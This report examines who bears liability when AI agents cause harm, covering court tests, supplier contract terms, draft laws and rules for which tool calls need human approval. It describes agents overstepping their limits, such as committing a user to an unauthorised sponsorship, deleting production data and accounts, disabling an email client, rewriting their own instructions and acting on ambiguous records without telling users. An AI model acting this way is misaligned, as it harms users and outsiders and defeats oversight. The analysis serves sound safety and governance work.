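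The difficulty is deciding where a long series of tool calls went wrong. Yao proposes that courts look at the specific harmful step and use the agent's log to answer four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated role and permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible action or one affecting outsiders, taken without confirmation?

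When an agent causes harm by pursuing a person's goal in an unauthorised way, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor to achieve a result, without controlling how, is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would instead hold responsible the companies that gave the agent its powers without suitable limits.

The paper applies this to the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a way to get what he had asked for, but he had not authorised it. Yao argues that the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the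 system had no spending limit or confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay, he might share the fault.

Yao compares an agent that abandons its goal and pursues a new one to an employee on a "frolic", an old legal term for leaving the job to do something purely personal. The employer is not liable for what happens on a frolic. Yao would likewise free the user from liability, but would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

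Both comparisons explain why the user might not have to pay, but they explain less well why the supplier should. A human contractor or employee can be sued, but an agent can't, so Yao has to use product liability to find another defendant. Herbosch notes that American product liability doesn't cover purely financial losses. If an agent strayed from its task and only cost someone money, the victim might have no claim under that part of Yao's scheme.

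Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also want courts to look past the agent to the people behind it. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for reasonable care. A causal diagram would then link the agent's actions to the developers, deployers and users who shaped them.

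In one example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was too general to show an intention to copy, and nobody can sue the agents. Tracing the causes should help a court see which human choices led to the copying. The court would still need a way to decide how much each choice mattered, and a good first step is to compare the costs of the safeguards each party omitted.

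Shared fault depends heavily on evidence, and the company most likely to be sued often controls the logs. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and would make the company that controlled them prove it wasn't at fault. This is a good solution when a company has failed to keep records, but it doesn't help a victim when complete records show that everyone took reasonable care.

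### Paying the victim first and dividing the bill later

Under strict liability with later contribution, a third party can recover the full amount from either the platform or the deployer, and whichever one pays can then claim a share from the other.

The best reason for this rule is that the victim usually had no way to prevent the harm. Herbosch gives the example of a cyclist who is hit by a partly self-driving car and doesn't know that AI is involved. Leaving the cyclist with the loss gives nobody a useful reason to behave differently.

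In the worked example, the platform should spend $1 million on the safeguard under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the victims then bear the remaining $2 million a year in losses, because the platform has taken reasonable care. Strict liability makes the suppliers bear those losses instead. The agent's price then includes more of the harm it causes, which discourages businesses from using it for work that isn't worth the risk.

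Herbosch favours a narrower version, in which developers would be strictly liable except when the harm results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice, or when the agent brings large benefits to outsiders. Deployers would be liable only for carelessness, but the standard of care would rise with their knowledge. A doctor who had full information about a simple diagnostic tool might face something close to strict liability for relying on it. Because Herbosch treats all the suppliers as a single "developer", the model developer and platform would still have to divide their share of the loss.

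Companies may withhold useful agents if they must pay for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefits. To reduce this risk, Herbosch suggests spreading some of the cost across society through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. That would make sense for an agent that helps discover medicines, but less for one that saves a single company some office work.

Another problem is that if the platform becomes insolvent, the deployer may have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor correct. That is harsh, but the third party had even less control. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem too. Insurers already sell cover for AI liability, and Yao suggests they could charge less for agents with good safeguards and logs.

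Contribution postpones the dispute about fault until the victim has received the money, and leaves it to companies that have the logs, contracts and technical staff needed to argue it.

### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

Several proposals in Congress, none of them law, would place more of the loss on developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by agents, in criminal as well as civil law. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

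*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules. But experts warn that existing American law may not cover agents that act against instructions. If they are right, lawsuits can do little to make suppliers careful until legislators or judges extend the law to cover such agents.

On 7 October, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

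The draft SAFE AI Act goes further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it would not override stronger state laws.

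Making developers liable for an agent's unintended actions suits failures that the model causes, since the developer is best placed to change how the model behaves. It is less suitable when a deployer gives an agent unnecessary access or a vague instruction and the agent deletes data as a result. Nobody may have intended the deletion, but the deployer could have prevented it most easily. Such a law would be fairer if a developer that compensated the victim could recover a share from a careless deployer. Because the proposal covers harm to third parties, it may not help a deployer that loses its own database.

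Some European legislators want to revive AI liability rules after the European Commission withdrew its earlier proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports a split in the European Parliament. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", rejecting the idea that innovation should excuse AI companies.

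In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the problem of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. The debate also covers harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Dividing the loss between platform and deployer is easier in those cases because the developer is often both, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face attack.

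### A default division by cause of failure

A fair default would let a third party recover from either the platform or the deployer, then divide the cost between the two companies according to what failed. The same division can apply when the deployer itself suffers the loss. No single rule works well for every loss, and the companies may agree on a different split in their contract. This default is a recommendation that goes beyond current law.

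| Cause of failure | Who should bear the loss by default | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| **Model behaviour:** the agent ignores a clear instruction | The platform, which can then claim from the model developer | The deployer knew about this specific failure and could have avoided it cheaply |
| **Unsafe platform default:** deletions are immediate and permanent unless someone changes a setting | The platform | The deployer knowingly turned off a safe setting |
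| **Excessive permissions:** an agent that only needs to read data can also delete it | The deployer | The platform offered no narrower permission, or hid it |
| **Bad instruction:** an employee names the wrong database | The deployer | The platform could have caught the mistake with a cheap check |
| **Faulty tool:** a correct request produces the wrong result | The tool provider | The platform or deployer chose a tool it knew was unreliable |
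| **No fault:** harm occurs despite every reasonable safeguard | The platform for a third party's loss; the deployer for its own loss if it knew the remaining risk | The platform can't pay, or never explained the risk |

The loss is hardest to divide when an unsafe default gives the agent excessive permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the personal assistant OpenClaw, when installed on someone's own computer, can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. A deployer that accepts this default has given the agent too much access, but the supplier made that the easiest choice. The supplier should bear more of the loss if most customers would need less access, and the deployer should bear more if it rejected a narrower option that was easy to find.

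A deployer that turns on an autonomous mode shouldn't automatically bear the whole loss. Yao would increase the user's share of fault if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Permission to send routine replies without review would not cover making up damaging claims about someone. Similarly, a deployer that lets an agent delete temporary files has not accepted the risk of losing its customer database.

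Many losses have more than one cause. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers test agents for two weeks in a live laboratory environment. One agent, trying to protect confidential information, disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting emails. The model's response was excessive, but the owner had also given the agent broad access without the tool it needed. If this had caused a loss in a business, the platform and deployer should both have paid, with the larger share going to whichever had passed up the cheaper and more obvious safeguard.

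The agents in that study could also rewrite their own instruction files, so the agent may have written an instruction that looks like the deployer's mistake. If the platform allows such changes by default and keeps no record of them, it should bear the loss unless it can show that a person wrote the instruction.

When everyone has taken reasonable care, the loss can't be divided by fault. The platform should normally bear a third party's loss because it can spread the cost over all its customers. In the worked example, the four remaining incidents would add $200 a year to each deployer's bill. If the platform is too small to pay, or the agent is free software with no company behind it, the deployer should pay the third party, and should consider insurance before giving the agent access to anything valuable.

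## Writing the division into contracts

A platform and a deployer can agree in advance who bears a loss, and a court settling a dispute between them will usually start from that agreement. A deployer that signs up online gets the platform's standard terms, which leave most of the loss from an agent's actions with the deployer, whatever caused the failure.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using them. Anthropic defines an output as any response the model generates, which seems to include a tool call. If so, a customer whose software runs every deletion command as soon as the model returns it has skipped a check it agreed to make.

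OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on "dots", the company's personal agents, and related features. The user is responsible for what the agents do and buy, and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

Anysphere makes Cursor (now called Grok Build), the coding agent in the PocketOS case. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, a customer that lets the software run code without review assumes all the risks, including data loss, so it matters whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. The clause doesn't specify who at the customer must turn on running without review, so one developer's choice in a settings menu may make the whole company bear the risk.

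Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) promises that AI features will process a customer's data only in accordance with the customer's documented instructions. The phrase comes from data protection law, but a customer could argue that Salesforce broke the promise if its agent erased records unasked. However, Salesforce accepts no responsibility for data that a connected third-party application deletes. In a 2025 policy, it also left customers to determine whether their use of AI was safe.

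The table compares the financial terms of the other three suppliers. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Indirect loss is, roughly, knock-on harm, such as a contract the deployer loses because its systems are down. The OpenAI terms come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement. A new version replaced it on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI kept the cap and the exclusion of indirect loss. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* apply to customers who have no master agreement with the company.

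| Terms | Supplier indemnifies customer for | Customer indemnifies supplier for | Losses excluded | Cap on supplier's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims | Claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Indirect loss, including lost profits and data | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims | Claims over its content, its applications, or use that breaks the agreement | Indirect loss, including lost profits, with some exceptions | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
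| Anysphere, master agreement | Intellectual property claims | Claims that its data infringes rights, or over use that breaks the agreement | Indirect loss, and any loss of data, revenue or profit | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anysphere, online terms | Nothing | Misuse, breach of the terms or the law, claims over its inputs | Indirect loss, including lost profits | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |

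Small differences in wording could matter a great deal after a deletion. Anthropic lists lost data among the indirect losses it excludes, so a customer might argue that the cost of rebuilding a database is a direct loss and therefore recoverable. Anysphere's master agreement rules that argument out by excluding loss of data "whether direct or indirect".

All three companies supply their services "as is", but OpenAI, and Anysphere in its master agreement, also promise that the service will work largely as its documentation describes. If a documented safeguard failed, a deployer could rely on that promise, though the exclusions and the cap would still limit what it could recover. The deployer would have a weaker claim if the safeguard was only advertised, because Anysphere's master agreement replaces any earlier understanding between the parties.

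None of the suppliers' indemnities in the table covers an outsider whose servers an agent broke into or whose files it deleted. The newsletter secureagentics describes a chief executive who assumed that the model's supplier would be responsible if the model went rogue, which is mostly wrong under these terms. But the newsletter overstates the customer's obligations when it claims that customers indemnify Anthropic for any use of outputs. Anthropic's clause is narrower, though it leaves unclear whether a customer has broken a usage policy that forbids hacking if the agent hacks a server unasked. A deployer should get an answer in writing, because the deployer's indemnity to the supplier has no cap under any of the three negotiable agreements.

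### What a cap does to a $2 million loss

Suppose a deployer pays a platform $5,000 a month for an agent. The agent deletes the deployer's order database without permission, causing a $2 million loss, and the platform is entirely at fault. If the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, the platform pays at most $60,000. The deployer bears the remaining $1.94 million, or 97% of the loss.

Now suppose the contract has a separate $1 million cap for unauthorised destructive actions. The deployer recovers $1 million and bears half the loss. The higher cap also makes the platform's share of the fault matter again:

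| Platform's share of the fault | Its share of the loss | What it pays under the $60,000 cap | What it pays under the $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000,000 | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 70% | $1,400,000 | $60,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |

With the ordinary cap, there is no point arguing about fault once the platform's share passes 3%.

Even the higher cap may provide less than its amount suggests, because it applies only to losses the contract hasn't excluded. If $1.7 million of the loss is lost profit and $300,000 is the cost of rebuilding the data, an exclusion of lost profits reduces the claim to $300,000. An exclusion of all data loss could reduce it to nothing. The clause creating the higher cap should therefore list the losses it covers, such as restoring data, emergency staff and refunds to customers, and state that the general exclusions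 don't apply to them.

A low cap also weakens the platform's reason to be careful. In the previous section's worked example, a $1 million safeguard would prevent 16 of 20 yearly incidents, each costing a deployer $500,000. If a $60,000 cap applied to each claim, the safeguard would still prevent $8 million of harm but would save the platform only $960,000 in compensation, less than the $1 million it costs. The platform might build it to protect its reputation, but its contracts would give it no financial reason to.

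Platforms have serious reasons to resist higher caps. The deployer chooses whether the agent can reach a test database or a bank's payment records, and the platform's fee is often the same either way. One faulty update could also affect many customers at once. If 500 of them each claimed $1 million, the platform would owe $500 million. The parties could agree on a higher fee for a higher cap, or tie the cap to the insurance the platform can buy.

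### Clauses worth negotiating

A special cap for "unauthorised" deletions is hard to apply if nobody can tell which deletions were unauthorised. The contract should therefore list what the agent may do. For example, it might let the agent delete rows in a test database without approval, require a named manager's approval for any deletion in production, and limit spending to $500 a day. A platform may resist because it can't promise that a model will keep to the list, and because the deployer can widen the agent's access without telling the platform. The deployer may also resist, since it will look responsible for whatever the list permits and must amend the list for each new use.

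The deployer should also ask that the agent hold or delay irreversible actions by default. Platforms worry that customers will dislike the interruptions and that delays will break automated work. They will probably want the deployer to bear the loss if it turns a default off, as Anysphere already requires of customers who run code without review. The deployer could accept this if a named manager has to sign for the change and the deployer bears only losses from the actions that the setting controls.

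Contracts can also leave a gap in notice of model changes. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised notice only of updates that materially reduce what the service can do. Anysphere's master agreement lets it change its service if the change doesn't materially limit or harm what the customer receives. Neither promise clearly covers a new model that is more capable but also more likely to work around obstacles. A deployer could ask for 30 days' notice and the right to keep the old model while it tests the new one. Platforms will object that security fixes can't wait and that running old models is expensive. Notice also creates a risk for the deployer, because the platform can blame it for a later loss if it didn't test the new model.

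After an incident, both the platform and the deployer need the record of tool calls, approvals and model versions, and the platform may hold most of it. Anysphere may use its technical logs for its own purposes, but its master agreement gives customers no right to a copy. A customer that cancels its contract after an incident could also lose evidence, since both OpenAI and Anysphere generally delete customers' data about a month after termination. A better clause would require the platform to preserve the logs as soon as the deployer reports an incident and to hand over a copy within, for example, five working days. Platforms fear that handing over logs would reveal trade secrets or other customers' data, and provide evidence for a claim against them. Deployers may not want a platform to store detailed logs either, because these can contain confidential data and show the deployer's own mistakes.

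The duty to restore data is best assigned to the company that stores it. Anysphere leaves backups to the customer and accepts no obligation to recover data, which is defensible when another company hosts the database. The host's contract could specify how long deleted data stays recoverable and how much recent data a restoration may lose. It could also set a deadline for telling the customer whether recovery is possible. Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS this after more than 30 hours. Hosts may object that keeping deleted data costs money and conflicts with requests to erase it permanently. In return for accepting the duty, they can ask the deployer to keep and test a separate backup, though many deployers would rather avoid that work.

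A deployer negotiating indemnities can cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere, which already accept uncapped liability for certain intellectual property claims, a risk that depends partly on how developers trained the models. By the same reasoning, a platform could cover outsiders' claims when its agent ignores a clear limit or its default settings are unsafe. The deployer would cover claims caused by its own instructions or by excessive permissions. This follows the previous section's division by cause of failure. The platform will reply that it can't see every system its agent might reach, and the deployer may fear an open-ended bill for one employee's vague instruction. One sensible exception could follow OpenAI's indemnity for infringing outputs, which doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

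Finally, the contract must address the tool providers' own terms. A pass-through term makes one company's conditions binding on the next company in the chain. Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026) makes customers solely responsible for having the rights they need from Google or Microsoft when they connect certain email and calendar products. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has revised its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI acts on a customer's account, including through a third-party tool the customer connected. A deployer should ask the platform to list any pass-through terms and to pass on the benefit of any claim it has against a tool provider that causes a loss.

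The platform risks a loss because the liability caps along the chain may not match. If it promises a deployer $1 million but can recover only $60,000 from the host at fault, it bears the other $940,000. Deployers also have reason to resist, since each set of terms adds duties they had no part in negotiating.

Where the parties write these clauses also matters, because one contract document can override another. Anysphere's order form prevails over its master agreement, so the master agreement won't override a clause negotiated in the order form. OpenAI's service terms prevail over its main agreement. A deployer that negotiates shared responsibility for an agent's actions therefore needs to state that its clause overrides the service terms and that OpenAI can't change the clause without the deployer's signature.

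### Where contracts stop working

A liability cap between a platform and a deployer doesn't reduce what an outsider can claim. In Singapore's hypothetical case, the cloud host could seek to recover its whole loss from Company Y, however low the cap in Y's terms with Alice. An indemnity only determines who reimburses whom afterwards. If the company that gave it is insolvent, the other company still has to pay what it owes the victim.

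A contract can't remove some liabilities. Companies can't contract out of the EU's strict liability for defective products, for example. IMDA also points to two Singapore statutes that limit disclaimers, the Unfair Contract Terms Act and the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act. Under the first, which closely follows a British act of the same name, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms are valid only if they are reasonable. A $60,000 cap would probably be easier to defend against a bank with its own lawyers than against a three-person firm that couldn't negotiate the terms.

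A deployer may first have to establish which country's limits apply. Anthropic's terms specify Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law for everyone else. Anysphere's master agreement specifies Texas law. A deployer in Singapore might therefore have to argue that Singapore's statute applies. Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so courts may publish few rulings on whether these caps are enforceable when an agent causes the loss.

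A signature is also poor evidence of real consent when one side had no power to change the terms. IMDA's working group warned that a stronger party could reserve the right to cancel any contract its agent made. A large buyer with that right could keep its agent's good bargains and cancel the bad ones, while a small supplier could cancel neither. The group was most concerned about consumers, who may understand the risks least.

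The same imbalance affects warnings. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reported that Cursor had added a warning that its suggestions might contain errors and fail on complex tasks, and had made users bear all the risks of using them. Suppliers can fairly argue that nobody can list every way an agent might fail, and that a business unwilling to take the risk can give the agent less to do. Some of IMDA's group asked whether there should be a limit to how far a company can escape responsibility for a bad outcome by warning that it might happen. The UK's data protection regulator, quoted by secureagentics, similarly wrote that making end users responsible for governance is "unlikely to be workable in all cases".

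For now, IMDA's group wants suppliers to explain their agents' abilities and limits in language users can understand, and not to overstate reliability while also using sweeping disclaimers. A warning should shift risk to the deployer only if the deployer can act on it. For example, if a supplier disclosed that its agent had deleted something without being asked in 3 of every 1,000 test runs, a deployer could remove the agent's power to delete. If the deployer chose not to, it would be much fairer to hold it responsible for the risk it had accepted.

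## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An approval step, where software holds an action until a named person allows or refuses it, can prevent losses such as a wiped database or a wrong payment. A contract only settles who pays for them afterward. But approval takes time, and someone who has to approve every harmless action soon stops reading the requests, so the deployer has to choose which actions to hold.

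### The argument for approval

The argument has four premises:

1. Some errors are permanent, or very expensive to reverse.
2. Agents make such errors at a rate above zero.
3. A person who sees the action beforehand can detect some of these errors.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it averts.

Some errors cannot be undone, such as leaking a document that a stranger then reads. Developers also admit that their agents still make serious mistakes. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model sometimes engaged in "reckless or destructive actions". In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, but the risk is not zero.

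How often an agent makes mistakes depends heavily on what its tools show it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight for Sophia Silva when two reservations were in that name. If the search listed both records, or returned one with a count of two, the newest Claude and GPT models never went ahead. If it returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they acted in more than 90% of runs. The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the shop's lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

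A person can catch such an error only by knowing or seeing something the agent didn't. Sophia Silva would know which flight was hers, but a clerk looking at the same single search result as the agent would probably approve the cancellation. In these cases, improving the lookup may work better than adding an approval step. When the shop's lookup also required the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had when only one customer had that name.

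To judge whether the delay is worth it, a deployer can apply the Hand test to a single action. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of one review, including the wait. Holding the action pays if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, the business never recovers the money, the reviewer catches half the errors, and each review costs $2. Review then saves more than it costs only for payments above $4,000, since 0.001 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $2. If a better model halves the error rate, the threshold doubles to $8,000. If the agent must choose between two customers with the same name and picks the wrong one a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to $16. A good rule therefore depends on the circumstances of a call as well as the amount.

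How well the four premises hold depends on the action. A wrong calendar entry takes seconds to fix, while money sent in a wrong bank transfer may be impossible to recover. Errors are more likely when the request is ambiguous, and reviewers are more useful when they know the customer or the database. Waiting for approval can also cause harm. An agent that finds an intruder using a stolen password should probably lock the account at once, because an administrator can unlock it later but can't undo what the intruder does while the agent waits.

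The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because deployers rarely know *p*. Each extra request may also lower *d* for all the others as reviewers tire (approval fatigue). Irreversible actions seem to be rare, though. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible (e.g. emailing a customer), so requiring approval only for those would interrupt one call in 125. But Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. The company also examined each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over many calls.

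### Six tests for a tool call

Before setting a rule, a deployer can ask six questions about the action:

- **Reversibility:** Could someone restore the earlier state, and at what cost?
- **Size of loss:** How much could the worst plausible version of this call cost, counting everyone's losses?
- **Third parties:** Would someone who had no say in the matter bear part of the loss?
- **Legal commitment:** Could the action make a promise, place an order or accept terms in the business's name?
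- **Unusual pattern:** Does the call differ from what this agent normally does in this kind of task?
- **Time to notice:** How long would an error last before anyone saw it?

Whether an action can be reversed needs to be considered together with how long an error would take to notice, because people can undo only the errors they know about. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to restore what they had changed, and agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. Twelve agents acted even though a count showed a second matching record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they did this. Making an action reversible can therefore lead to more errors, and the deployer needs its own way of finding them.

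A legal commitment can also make an action impossible to reverse, even when undoing it would be technically simple. IMDA contrasts scheduling meetings, which an agent can reschedule after a mistake, with changes that trigger obligations elsewhere, such as a contract or a sale. If an agent places an order by mistake, deleting it from the business's own database doesn't cancel it with the supplier.

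The test for unusual behaviour would have been useful at PocketOS, where an agent working on a task in staging deleted a disk using a token meant for managing web domains. IMDA's examples are an agent that enters a system outside its work scope and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The test works well for adding approvals but badly for removing them, because a refund to the wrong customer may look exactly like the thousands of correct ones before it.

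Software can read some of the relevant facts from the tool call, including the amount, the recipient and often the number of rows. It can't detect that a table named "accounts_old" still holds paying customers' records, or that a friendly email amounts to accepting an offer. The deployer has to record such facts beforehand or require approval for every action in that category.

### A default for each kind of action

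The table applies the six tests to common kinds of action. Its defaults are a starting point for a business with ordinary commercial data, but a hospital would need stricter ones.

| Kind of action | Default | Make it stricter if | Relax it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Allow | The data is personal or confidential (log it); it contains passwords or access tokens (forbid) | No need |
| Writing | Allow and log | It replaces the only copy, changes a live system or edits sensitive records (hold) | The agent is working in a disposable test copy (allow) |
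| Deleting | Hold for approval | The target is a backup (forbid) | The agent made the file itself, or someone would notice an error well within the recovery period (allow and log) |
| Transferring value | Hold for approval | The agent chose a payee that nobody has verified (forbid) | The payee is known and the payment is within both a single and a cumulative limit (allow and log) |
| Contacting third parties | Hold for approval | The message makes a legal claim or admits fault (forbid) | The wording is fixed and commits the business to nothing, such as an appointment reminder (allow and log) |
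| Changing permissions | Forbid | Already the strictest | An administrator has requested a specific, temporary change to someone else's access (hold) |

If an action fits two rows, the stricter one should apply. An action that fits no row should wait for a person's approval. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action by default when the business has no approval policy for it or the approver can't be reached. This may stop work overnight, so a deployer that needs an agent to run at night also needs someone on call.

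Permission changes have the strictest default because they can undo the limits in every other row. For example, a limit on deletion means little if the agent can give itself the right to delete.

Finer rules within a row are easy to write but hard to get right. For databases, Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything*, a republished blog post, suggests holding a command for approval if it has no WHERE clause, affects more than about 1,000 rows, or removes or empties a whole table. These rules would catch many disasters, but not the invented clean-up command that deleted 214 accounts, some belonging to paying customers, because it had a WHERE clause and affected far fewer than 1,000 rows. Row counts measure the size of a change, but a business may lose more from ten important rows than from 10,000 trivial ones.

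Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets stricter defaults for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run system commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval of a system command can be permanent for that project or command. Permanent approval is riskier, since a command that is harmless on one target can be ruinous on another, as with Prisma's comparison command. Tencent partly addresses this by having CodeBuddy ask again when a previously approved command looks suspicious. Users can relax the defaults for low-risk projects, such as a prototype with no access to live systems.

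### Singapore's checkpoints and the Five Eyes advice

IMDA recommends requiring approval at four kinds of checkpoint. The first two are high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may trigger liability, and irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. The other two are unusual behaviour and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase price.

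In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise requiring a person's approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They also advise quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since an agent or an attacker could otherwise erase the evidence of a mistake.

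Both documents cover deletion, and both treat impact and reversibility as reasons for approval. Their other examples reflect their different readers. IMDA, writing for businesses in general, includes payments and messages to customers. The security agencies concentrate on actions that could disable a system or leak its contents. A deployer that copied only one set of examples might let an agent promise refunds unsupervised (if it used the agencies') or overlook data leaving through a web request (if it used IMDA's).

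They also differ on unusual behaviour. IMDA makes it a reason to seek approval, whereas the agencies deal with it mainly through monitoring, which can raise an alert or pause the agent. An alert would probably come too late to stop a command that destroys a database in nine seconds.

The agencies say more firmly that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and should not delegate that choice to the agent. The Sophia Silva tests show why, because even a cautious model can't ask about a second reservation if it has no sign that one exists. Agents that stop to ask on their own initiative are still useful. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warned that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

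The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Approval is still needed under that advice because a low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action, and the agencies explicitly call for controls that stop an agent from moving from one to the other unsupervised. Few businesses that already use agents for payments or live databases are likely to restrict them to low-risk tasks. On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval of high-impact or sensitive actions, and added that people should be able to reverse an agent's actions where necessary.

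### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that automates business software, set these rules before it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent reads each internal request and either resolves it or sends it to a person. According to the company's case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos first scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

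| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms, with no engineer involved; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Accounting code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releasing software to live systems, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

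Asking whether a reviewer could catch an error is a good addition to the usual questions about severity and reversibility. If an error would be severe and nobody could realistically spot it beforehand, an approval step would give false comfort, and it is safer not to let the agent take the action. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the forbidden actions as safeguards improve.

Its largest category looks too permissive, though. Someone can reverse a password reset by resetting the password again, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy confidential files long before the next audit, which covers only a sample. The user's confirmation doesn't help, because the impostor gives it. Adding a question about how long an error would go unnoticed might have moved some resets up a tier. Dayos also puts access requests in the automated group and permission modifications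 in the forbidden one, without explaining how to tell them apart.

The percentages describe one company's mix of tickets, so 60% automation isn't a target for other businesses. They also measure the volume of work, not its risk. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates for any of the three groups.

### How much a "destructive" label is worth

A deployer with hundreds of tools may hope to use the tools' own labels to decide which calls to hold for approval. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's description include four labels: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so an application should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. The application might then let read-only tools run and show a confirmation prompt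 before destructive ones.

The main weakness is that the tool's supplier writes the label, and nothing in the protocol checks it. A malicious supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. An honest supplier can mislabel a tool by mistake, or because they have a different idea of what counts as destructive. The label also describes the tool rather than the particular call. For example, a tool that runs any database command can be used to list a table's columns or to empty the table.

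Many tools have no safety labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen tool servers and succeeded with 195. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had no labels. On each server, either all the tools had labels or none did, which suggests that labels are missing more because developers never used the feature than because they were unsure about particular tools.

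Applications often ignore the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to tools. In their default settings, 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and in 39 a "destructive" label made no difference. An estimated 90% of destructive tools also had no confirmation step of their own.

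The researchers then calculated what would happen if applications asked for approval before using any tool not labeled as safe. Among the 25 applications, the share of pairings of an application with a destructive tool that had no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairings involved destructive tools labeled as safe. Adding tools that the researchers' scanner had missed raised the remaining share to at least 10.6% across all 41 products. These figures count possible pairings under default settings, not how often people use them.

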